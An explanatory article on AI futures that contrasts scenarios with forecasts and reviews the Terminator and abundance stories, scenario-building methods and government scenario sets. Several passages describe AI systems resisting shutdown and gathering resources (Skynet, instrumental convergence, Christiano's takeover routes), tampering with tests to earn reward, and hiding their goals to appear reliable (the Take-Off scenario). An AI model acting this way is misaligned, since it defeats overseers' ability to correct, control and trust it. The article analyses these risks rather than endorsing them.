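# Scenarios of the AI future: the Terminator story, the abundance story and the debate between them

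## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human intelligence, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Nobody knows how capable these systems will become or how they will affect the societies that use them, and people argue about both questions largely by telling stories. Two stories dominate popular culture. In the Terminator story, named after James Cameron's 1984 film, AI becomes humanity's adversary and seizes power, often by force. In the abundance story, AI stays benign and makes goods, health and leisure plentiful for everyone. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, both stories make the future seem inevitable, and people who think this way can overlook the many other futures AI might have.

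Governments, companies and researchers also describe possible AI futures, which they usually call scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions, but its author doesn't claim that it will. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date so that people can later check and score it.

Climate science makes much the same distinction. The *Working Group II* report of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future state of the world. Under the same definitions, a description of the future becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". Usage is looser elsewhere. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the methods of futures studies, counts some predictions as scenarios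 because many practitioners do, but concedes that the founders of the method would have objected.

### One claim, written twice

A forecaster might write of Britain, "There is a 20 per cent chance that in 2035 fewer than half of adults aged 16 to 64 will have a job." The 20 per cent is only an illustration, but the sentence has the form of a forecast because anyone can check it against the employment figures in 2036. The Brier score, a common scoring method, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and this forecaster would get 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it did not. A single result proves little about a 20 per cent claim, but the average score over a hundred such claims separates good forecasters from bad ones.

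A scenario writer could reach the same end point by assuming that AI systems do most office work more cheaply than people by 2030, and that no law stops employers from replacing staff. In this scenario, employers first stop hiring graduates and then close whole departments. People who lose office jobs compete for care and building work, and wages there fall. By 2035 fewer than half of adults have a job, and the government supports the rest with a tax on AI companies' profits.

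This scenario would not have failed if three quarters of British adults had jobs in 2035, because its author never said it would happen. A reader can still test it by asking whether each step follows from the last, whether a government facing that much unemployment would really wait five years to pass a law, and how the story would end if AI systems helped office workers instead of replacing them.

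A careful writer would not offer the whole story as a prediction, because all of its parts are unlikely to come true together even if each one is likely. The story contains about five developments. If each had a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. Adding details to make the story more vivid lowers that chance further.

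Authors often mix scenarios and forecasts. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, offers five contrasting futures, says that they are not predictions and declines to estimate how likely each one is. But it also contains some loose forecasts. In the foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser says it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, and one of the key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

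Forecasts can also be used as scenarios. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents five growth scenarios, several of which began as somebody's expectation or estimate. One comes from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that economic growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade, a rate at which an economy doubles in under three years. Another rests on a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates a modest boost. A third is human extinction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI, think superintelligent AI would probably cause. Yudkowsky has called it his "mainline view" that growth stays at 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly dies. He offers this as a forecast, but it serves as a scenario in a table with four alternatives, where the person using it need not claim that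 it is likely.

### From nuclear war to the oil price

The word "scenario" came from Hollywood, where it meant the outline of a proposed film. According to Mechanical Dolphin's blog essay *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the screenwriter Leo Rosten brought it to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force.

The strategist Herman Kahn made the method famous. He joined RAND in 1947 and founded his own think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961 (Farsight, *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*). He studied nuclear war between the superpowers, which had no past cases to learn from. Kahn wrote out different sequences of events that could lead to such a war, to show the Air Force how many outcomes were possible. He insisted that the sequences were hypothetical, and Millett (2014) notes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that he saw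 no use for probabilities in them.

The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* argues that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. Writing one also forces an analyst to deal with details and dynamics that are easy to skip in an abstract discussion. Critics object that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. The institute replies that scenarios are not tools for prediction, and that critics cannot be sure what the future will contain. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a scenario as a failed prediction, but it doesn't explain how to tell a useful scenario from an idle one, because the same defense could be made of almost any story about an unknown future.

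Pierre Wack, an economist at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, expected more of scenarios. In the 1960s Shell planned with detailed forecasts that looked six years ahead. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that the trouble with forecasts is that they are often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which holds for years at a time, but they fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. In one of his examples, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

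Wack's early attempts did not help Shell's managers much. In France he combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, and got four futures. They led to obvious and contradictory advice. But the exercise taught him to separate what was uncertain from what was already determined. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, he wrote, you know that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

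His team then looked for the equivalent in oil. They studied each exporting country and found none with both large reserves and the capacity to spend the oil income. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would do better to leave much of its oil in the ground. Demand for imports, however, was climbing fast. A supply disruption looked almost inevitable, and in September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers a family of scenarios that placed it in 1975.

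They added another family of scenarios, in which enough oil somehow remained available, to expose what the managers already believed. One, which became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, made the company's normal outlook hard to defend by spelling out the three very unlikely things it required at once: great luck in exploration everywhere, producing countries content to drain their reserves for the benefit of their customers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

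Even so, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that planners should aim to change managers' picture of the world rather than to produce a good document, because managers base their decisions on that picture. Scenarios that left it unchanged were, in his phrase, "like water on a stone". The 1973 scenarios, which preceded that October's oil embargo, therefore treated the disruption as the normal expectation and spelled out what it meant for each part of the business.

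This episode made the method's reputation, and people often retell it as a successful prediction. Wack got the timing wrong by about two years, which hardly mattered on his own view of scenarios. But he did make a prediction, which makes it harder to separate scenarios neatly from forecasts. By 1973 his team was certain that a disruption was coming, and the scenarios covered when it would come, how high prices would go and how governments would respond. The best-known accounts also come from insiders. Wack ran the work himself, and Wilkinson and Kupers had both worked at Shell. Their *Living in the Futures* (2013) does report that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and that the company nearly shut the practice down at least three times.

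### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

People who study the future sort ideas about it with four words. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, defines them as follows:

- A possible future might happen, although it may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. His example is the faster-than-light warp drive of science fiction.
- A plausible future could happen, given how we currently understand nature and society to work.
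- A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point that way.
- A preferred (or preferable) future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen.

Probable futures are a subset of plausible futures, which are a subset of possible ones. Preferred futures can fall into any of these categories, since people can want something likely or something outlandish. Voros treats each label as a subjective judgement that someone makes in the present, and that judgement can change while the idea stays the same. The Moon landing, for example, was once considered ridiculous, then moved through most of the other categories before it happened.

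Scenario writers use the word "plausible" more than any other, but whether a scenario seems plausible depends on what the reader believes about how the economy works. Someone who assumes that AI systems will soon do scientific research, and that companies can run millions of copies of them, may find economic growth of 30 per cent a year plausible. Another reader, who assumes that the pace depends on building power stations and factories and getting permission for them, may find it absurd. They disagree because they start from different assumptions, not because either has made a mistake in logic.

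This creates a problem for a method that is supposed to challenge beliefs. The Hudson Institute called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario, because decision-makers must recognise the behaviour in it. But it also warned against keeping to the most plausible cases, because events that most observers would have dismissed keep happening. Early on at Shell, Wack encouraged his team to consider any logically possible scenario, but according to Wilkinson and Kupers this left too many to be useful. Somebody has to choose among them, and that person's assumptions affect the choice. This is why it matters what a scenario leaves out, which is one of the two tests that *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of Wack, attributes to him. The other is whether the scenario leads anyone to act.

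### Different scenarios for different jobs

In an exploratory scenario, the writer starts from the present and works out what could happen, for example to British jobs if AI keeps improving at its present rate. In a normative scenario, the writer starts from a future that somebody wants and works out a path to it, for example to a three-day working week in Britain by 2035 with no loss of pay. Some writers use "normative" more widely. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* also includes futures that people want to avoid, and defends starting from quite unlikely goals, such as world government, when the point is to focus attention on something important. Improbability is therefore a weak objection to a normative scenario. It is a better objection that no believable path leads to the future it describes, or that only some people would want that future.

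The Government Office for Science scenarios are exploratory, and they leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against them. A reader who misses this will mistake some of them for gloomy predictions, because the government does nothing new in them to prevent the harm.

Scenarios can be written alone or in sets. A set of contrasting scenarios shows a range of possible futures. A single detailed story, such as *AI 2027*, a dated account of a race towards very powerful AI, follows one path closely enough for readers to see how each event might cause the next, but they can easily forget the other possible paths. With a set of three, readers may take the middle scenario as the best guess, as managers at Shell did. Shell began with six or seven scenarios at a time and commonly used three by the mid-1970s, but because of this problem the norm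 from 1989 was two.

A pair of scenarios can also fail if one future is simply good and the other simply bad. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that Shell avoided such pairs because "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell." The Terminator and abundance stories are such a pair.

### What AI scenarios disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence come up often in AI scenarios, and writers define them in slightly different ways. AGI is AI that matches people at most mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

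An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It requires no malice or consciousness. For example, if developers reward a system for passing tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests.

Scenarios that assume equally fast AI progress can still turn out very differently. The Government Office for Science sorts its five futures by speed first, but two of them, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, both assume that AI in 2030 will match most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new kinds of job appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks, many lose their jobs, and the profits go largely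 abroad. Three assumptions other than speed account for most of the difference between hopeful AI scenarios and frightening ones.

One is who or what is in control. If AI systems do what people intend, even superintelligence may be a very good tool. If the systems are misaligned and nobody can correct them, the same capability becomes a threat, as in the office's fastest scenario, Take-Off.

Another question is what happens to paid work. AI can make workers more productive or replace them. If it replaces them, an economy can grow quickly while many households lose their income, because most people live on wages.

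The remaining assumption is about who holds power, including who owns the most capable systems and who can withhold something those systems need. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the development of the most advanced AI, and a large share of the gains to go to those companies, their investors and whoever controls key inputs. If so, AI could work exactly as its owners intend and produce enormous wealth, but most people would still depend on the owners or on governments for a share of it.

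## What do the Terminator and abundance stories say, and where do they come from?

In both the Terminator and abundance stories, machines become extremely capable, but the stories differ in who controls the machines. Writers told versions of both long before anyone built a computer.

### Skynet and its ancestors

*The Terminator* (1984) is mostly a chase film. A cyborg assassin arrives in Los Angeles from 2029 to kill a waitress, Sarah Connor, and a soldier, Kyle Reese, follows it back to protect her. Reese tells her the AI story. A company called Cyberdyne Systems built a computer network, Skynet, for the American military, which trusted it to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. Its machines then herded the survivors into extermination camps. Sarah's future son leads the human resistance, and Skynet, close to defeat,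 sends the assassin to stop him from being born.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet takes charge of America's strategic defence on 4 August 1997, with no human decisions left in the system. It learns faster and faster and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

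Most ordinary people in this future are dead, in camps or fighting in the ruins. But the heroes of the 1991 film set out to prevent it. They persuade the engineer whose work leads to Skynet to destroy his research, and a reprogrammed Terminator helps them blow up the laboratory. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on the film, Curtin points out that this Terminator learns not to kill. Curtin thinks most viewers remember the apocalypse better, but cites no research on audiences.

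Stories of this kind are old. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*, from about 800 BCE. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist brings a creature to life and abandons it in disgust. The lonely creature asks him for a companion. He starts to make one, then destroys it for fear that the pair would breed a race that threatened humanity. Unlike Skynet, the creature has a grievance against its maker, and it takes revenge by killing his friend and his bride.

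Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is closer to the films and combines the abundance story with the Terminator story. A factory sells artificial workers, and its manager promises that they will make goods so cheap that poverty will disappear and nobody will have to work. The robots take over the work, and governments also use them as soldiers. People stop having children. Then the same robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder.

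The first computers revived these fears. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspapers from Alan Turing's day that warned thinking machines might make humans extinct or leave them pushing buttons for an "aristocracy of super-minds". The newspapers also expected the machines to take people's jobs.

### How much of the film do researchers believe?

Researchers who worry about AI taking over usually begin their argument with a system that has an ordinary goal. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to maximise a factory's output. The factory will make less if somebody switches the system off, and more if the system controls more money, electricity and machinery. The system therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources, although nobody gave it either aim. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would end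 up with the same intermediate goals.

This argument needs a system capable enough to overcome human resistance, with goals that conflict with human control. The system doesn't have to hate people, because they only have to be in its way. It doesn't have to be conscious either, although the 1991 film treats self-awareness as the turning point. A system that plans well enough would take the same steps with or without an inner life. It also doesn't need humanoid robots, since software can move money, break into other computers and give people instructions.

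Many people who take the danger seriously dislike the comparison with the films. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and that the film has damaged the cause because people picture armed robots that hate humanity and find the subject ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris, interviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2018, called spontaneously malicious AI a cartoon fear that nobody serious holds.

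Others think the film distracts people from more likely harms. Yisong Yue, a computer scientist whom Curtin quotes, accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but doesn't expect anything like what happens in these movies. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), worry that people who imagine AI as a robot will think about killer machines rather than biased software. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) makes a similar complaint about both utopian and dystopian stories, which it says exaggerate what AI can do.

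skluug, an anonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, thinks the comparison is roughly right. The post, whose author claims no expertise, reduces the case for concern to two statements: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. And Skynet doesn't hate anyone. Reese says that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second film it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew for much the same reason. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI villain compares humanity to a plague.

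The post also accuses the critics of motivated reasoning. According to the post, they deny that the danger is like the film because they don't want to sound silly, but then describe something that sounds exactly like it.

skluug is right about the motive. The films' dialogue is clear, and Piper's robots with a deep loathing for humanity come from some other film. The comparison is weaker on how the takeover happens. Skynet gets its power because people hand it a nuclear arsenal, but a more cunning system might have to acquire power without being noticed. Skynet also fights human guerrillas for about thirty years and loses. A superintelligent opponent would probably not give them a fair fight, and skluug concedes that in this respect the real danger would be worse than the film.

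Researchers also disagree about how quickly AI would take over. Skynet's takeover resembles Yudkowsky's fear that a single system will rapidly become strong enough to defeat everyone. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has described two slower routes. In one, AI systems gather influence, including over armies, until some breakdown leaves them in charge. Christiano says this route is more like *The Terminator*. In the other, there is no war, but people gradually lose the ability to steer society because they rely on systems that pursue easily measured targets.

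### From plenty to plenty for everyone

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, describe a civilisation in which superintelligent AIs called Minds run the spaceships and habitats. The Minds are friendly to humans, who live for centuries, don't need money and work only if they want to. In *Star Trek* the humans are still in command. Machines called replicators make meals and objects on request, and by the 24th century people on Earth have given up money.

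Both are set long after the change from scarcity to plenty, so they can skip the difficult part, which is explaining how it happened. *Star Trek* does give a reason for the end of poverty, but it is that humanity united after meeting aliens. Technology executives tell the abundance story as a claim about the coming decades, as the economist John Maynard Keynes did in 1930, so they have to explain how we might get there.

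Sam Altman (2021), the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, argues in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything" that prices should fall as AI takes over work, because wages are a large part of the cost of most things. If robots use solar power and materials they mine on the site to build a house on land you already own, the house costs little more than the rent of the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent falls too. Altman asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades, much as computing power has, which would bring the price of a $300,000 house down to about $300 after twenty years.

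But robots can't make more land. Altman assumes elsewhere in the essay that the value of American land will roughly double in ten years, so someone who owns none might be unable to afford a plot even if the house on it were nearly free. In *Three Observations*, a later essay, he says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This is even faster than the halving he imagined, but it applies only to AI. Houses and food also need land, energy and materials, so there is no reason to expect their prices to fall at the same rate.

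Altman doesn't think cheap goods will be enough. He warns that most people will end up worse off if policy doesn't change, because power will shift from workers to owners. He therefore proposes an American Equity Fund. Every year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute money and shares to every citizen over 18.

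Altman estimated that American companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion. If both double in a decade and then lose 15 per cent of their value because of the tax, they will be worth $136 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on this would raise $3.4 trillion a year, enough to give 250 million adults the roughly $13,500 each that he says they would get. Little of this depends on an AI boom, since by his account companies have at least doubled in value every decade on average over the past century.

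The political conditions are harder to meet. Congress would have to pass the tax and stop companies from moving abroad to avoid it. Altman also wants a constitutional amendment so that voters can't keep raising their own payments. He expects the scheme to be so popular that politicians who back it early will benefit. Five years later, people were still arguing about what to tax. Fortune (2026) described proposals from billionaires that included taxing labour less than capital and taxing the computing power that AI uses.

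In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so many more brilliant researchers might make them ten times as fast. He doubts that they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments depend on the results of others. His guesses include cures or prevention for nearly all natural infectious diseases, at least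 95 per cent fewer cancer cases and deaths, and lifespans of about 150 years. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to produce the list. His essay describes what could happen "if everything goes right", so the AI in it does what people intend.

Amodei treats getting cures to everyone as a separate problem from finding them. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years if governments, charities and AI companies make a huge effort. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present output per person within 5 to 10 years. At that rate, catching up would take closer to ten years even if the population didn't grow, because the region's output per person would rise from about $2,000 now to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten.

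He is much less sure how people would earn a living. He expects that for a while they will do the parts of each job that AI does badly. Eventually AI may become so good and cheap that this no longer works, and the current economic system will stop making sense. He suspects that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the solution, and that nobody has yet imagined the rest well.

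Altman explains how Americans would get an income but offers no such plan for the rest of the world. Amodei says more about poor countries and medicine but leaves the question of income open. He is confident that people will share the benefits partly because he believes fairness and cooperation tend to win in the end. He illustrates this with Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a citizen of the Culture beats a ruthless emperor at the emperor's own game. But Amodei also says that many existing treatments haven't reached everyone who needs them.

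### Four hopes and the fears inside them

The website Brewminate retells an old story about the philosopher René Descartes, which it describes as probably untrue. In the story, Descartes was so distraught by a death that he had a clockwork girl made, and she comforted him. He took her on a voyage to Sweden in 1649, hidden in a casket. When the sailors opened it, she sat up, and they threw her overboard in horror.

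In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal found this combination throughout the 300 works of fiction and non-fiction they surveyed. They sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear | What makes both possible |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more like machines | Technology that can remake the body |
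| Ease: people are free from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people's work | Machines that can do people's jobs |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other | Machines that are better company than people |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against them | Machines that can defeat people |

The paper says the hopes "contain inherent instabilities", because the conditions that would fulfil each one also make the bad outcome possible. Skynet is the clearest case. The American military wanted a machine that could defeat any enemy, and the one it got was powerful enough to turn against humans.

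Cave and Dihal think control connects each hope with its fear, but it matters who has that control. Skynet becomes a danger because nobody controls it. A system that replaces office workers can ruin them even under perfect control, because their employer is the one controlling it. The fear of obsolescence can therefore come true even if researchers solve misalignment completely.

These four pairs come from English-language Western stories, and people in other countries may imagine AI differently. The Royal Society notes that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

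### Both stories on one chart

In 2025 both stories appeared in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of America's central bank. Such institutions rarely model human extinction, as the columnist Thornhill noted in *Who's right about AI*. The article, Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, charts American output per person since 1870 and continues it to 2050 along four paths.

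One path continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent growth a year. In another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The remaining two show a singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output rises steeply. In the other, the machines become malevolent, humanity dies out and output per person falls to zero.

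Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. They called the extra 0.3 points a more reasonable scenario, in which Americans would be only a few thousand dollars a year better off by 2050. That figure is the lowest in a range of estimates by Goldman Sachs economists, which runs from 0.3 to 3 points with a median of 1.5. If output per person grew by the same amount as productivity, it would end the decade about 3 per cent above the old trend with the lowest estimate, 16 per cent with the median and 34 per cent with the highest.

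Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that the two singularity lines illustrate stories and don't come from a model. That is true, though Wynne and Derr labelled them hypothetical. A more serious problem is that Wynne and Derr's machines turn malevolent, a part of the Terminator story that researchers have dropped. Someone who finds evil machines unlikely still hasn't considered whether a capable system with an ordinary goal might be dangerous.

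The chart also doesn't show who gets the money. Output per person is an average, so the benign line would look the same if a handful of owners took all the gains.

### What both stories leave out

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible both treat AGI as inevitable and disagree only about whether it leads to extinction or flourishing. She wants people to ask first who builds these systems, what they build and who bears the consequences.

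The popular versions spend little time on such questions. The Terminator films cover the decision to give a computer control of nuclear weapons in a few lines of dialogue, and no court, regulator or election affects what happens next. Cyberdyne is a private company with a military customer, but the films don't dwell on who profits from Skynet or who should be held responsible for it. The Culture has no owners to tax. Altman does discuss ownership, but he writes far more about the design of his tax than about how a government would impose it on companies that might be richer and more powerful than any before them.

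Both stories also tend to treat humanity as a single group that survives, dies or gets rich together, but adoption of AI is uneven. Wynne and Derr report that most surveys put the share of firms using AI between 10 and 50 per cent, and that users are more often young, male and highly educated. Some studies also find that AI helps inexperienced workers more than experienced ones. Even two people in the same office could therefore have very different experiences of AI, as could people in rich and poor countries.

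A mixed outcome is hard to fit into either story. AI might cure most cancers and put millions of people out of work in the same decade, or obey its owners perfectly while they use it to spy on everyone else. According to remarks the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, AI will probably prove "profoundly positive" in the long run, but might first cause upheaval in labour markets and leave some workers worse off. How many workers this harms, and for how long, would depend partly on what governments and employers do in the meantime.

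## How do governments and institutes build a set of AI scenarios?

The Terminator and abundance stories each follow a single path. A government that also wants to plan for mixed outcomes needs a set of scenarios, and one way to build it is to split the future of AI into separate questions and combine the answers in different ways. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows.
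2. Describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each one by a chosen year.
3. List every combination of these outcomes.
4. Strike out the combinations that don't hold together.
5. Pick a few of the rest that differ in useful ways.
6. Write a story for each that explains how the world got there.

Listing the combinations and removing the incoherent ones is called morphological analysis. A team with two uncertainties hardly needs it. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for instance, combines AI progress and workers' skills into four futures. But every extra yes/no question doubles the number of combinations, so five questions give 32 and nine give 512.

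### Eight futures from three questions

Suppose a team wants to know what office work could look like in 2035. It asks whether AI systems do what their operators intend, whether AI has replaced most office workers, and whether a few companies own all the best systems. Each question has two possible answers, so combining them gives eight futures.

| Future | AI does as intended? | Workers replaced? | Few owners? | What it might look like |
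|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The owners grow rich, and former office workers depend on them or the government |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Office workers lose their jobs, but competition makes many services cheap |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | People keep their jobs and use AI rented from a few companies |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | AI is an ordinary office tool with many suppliers |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Most office work depends on a few systems with goals of their own |
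| 6 | No | Yes | No | Offices run on many unreliable systems, and failures are hard to trace |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | A few companies own dangerous systems that most employers avoid |
| 8 | No | No | No | Dangerous systems spread widely, but people still do most office work |

Someone on the team now proposes a rule that employers won't replace their staff with systems that don't do what the employers want. This sounds sensible, and it removes futures 5 and 6, leaving six futures.

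But the rule works only if employers can tell whether a system is reliable. A system that hid its goals would look perfectly reliable, and employers might hand it all their office work. By applying this reasonable rule, the team has deleted Future 5, the future that some researchers worry about most. It is close to Take-Off, one of the British government's five scenarios, in which the leading AI system conceals its aims while AI replaces workers on a huge scale.

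It could restore that future by adding a fourth question, whether operators can tell when a system misbehaves, and applying the rule only when they can. The table would then have 16 rows.

### Britain's five futures

Officials at the Government Office for Science wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with advice from more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They set two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and shortlisted 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

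The vote picked the most informative scenarios, which aren't necessarily the most likely. The office also deliberately left out largely benign futures, because most of its experts thought good results would require government action, and the scenarios include no action by the British government. None of the five scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so officials couldn't use them to test a policy in a world where countries work closely together.

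In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios. It kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, whether AI replaces workers or helps them, which it had previously treated as part of how widely people use AI. It again scored each scenario from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
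|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

- In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. AI share prices fall, the economy gains little, and mostly junior staff lose their jobs.
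- In Open Frontier, AI is about as capable as in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Many countries and companies benefit, and so do criminals and hostile states, whose attacks generally outpace defences.
- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, unemployment stays stable and wages rise. Earlier accidents have pushed countries to agree on safety standards.
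- In Transformation Economy, AI is just as capable, but two American companies dominate and employers automate quickly. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. People spend less, which cancels almost all of the economic growth that AI should have brought Britain.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and compresses decades of science into years. America and China race each other and neglect safety. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training and now controls critical systems.

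The most capable AI appears only in Take-Off, where people have also lost control of it. The set has no future in which AI far outperforms experts and reliably does what people intend. Amodei's version of the abundance story describes such a future, and the leading AI companies say they are working towards it. Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 combinations, so any five scenarios will leave out most of them, but an official who wanted to plan for this future would have to write an additional scenario.

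Both editions leave out new British policy. The office admitted in the earlier one that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030, so every scenario is unrealistic in at least this respect. The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently, because in Augmented Growth the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs.

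### From 512 futures to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It wanted factors that were as independent of each other as possible, so it dropped those that mattered mainly through something else. A shortage of AI chips, for instance, matters largely because it makes it less likely that AI will automate AI research. Nine yes/no questions remained:

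- Can AI agents reliably do multi-step office tasks?
- Can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to make very capable AI share its developer's goals?
- Is America's lead over China less than a year?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a very powerful model?
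- Are the American and Chinese governments racing for a decisive advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the European Union, signed a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI?

The centre considered putting job loss on the list, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment because of AI, but classed it as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The British scores suggest that this is too simple. AI is less capable in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, but it displaces more workers because employers more often use it to replace people. The scores are assumptions, not evidence about real labour markets, but they describe a coherent possibility that a team is unlikely to find if it treats job loss as a by-product of capability.

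Nobody can sensibly read 512 futures, so the centre looked for pairs and triplets of answers to remove. A rule against one pair of answers deletes a quarter of all combinations, and a rule against one triplet deletes an eighth. The centre describes four such rules:

- It removed arms races without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without very rapid progress.
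- If AI can't automate AI research, it is less likely to become dangerously capable. The centre therefore dropped futures that combined this with a failure to align AI with its developers' goals.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everybody while America's lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement.
- It left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse.

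The two rules about automated research together keep five-eighths of the combinations. The rule about the leading developer keeps seven-eighths of those, and the rule about open models keeps three-quarters of what remains, leaving 210. The centre then grouped these futures into about ten stories, based on the team's sense of what mattered to policymakers. This grouping affected which futures readers would see more than the rules did.

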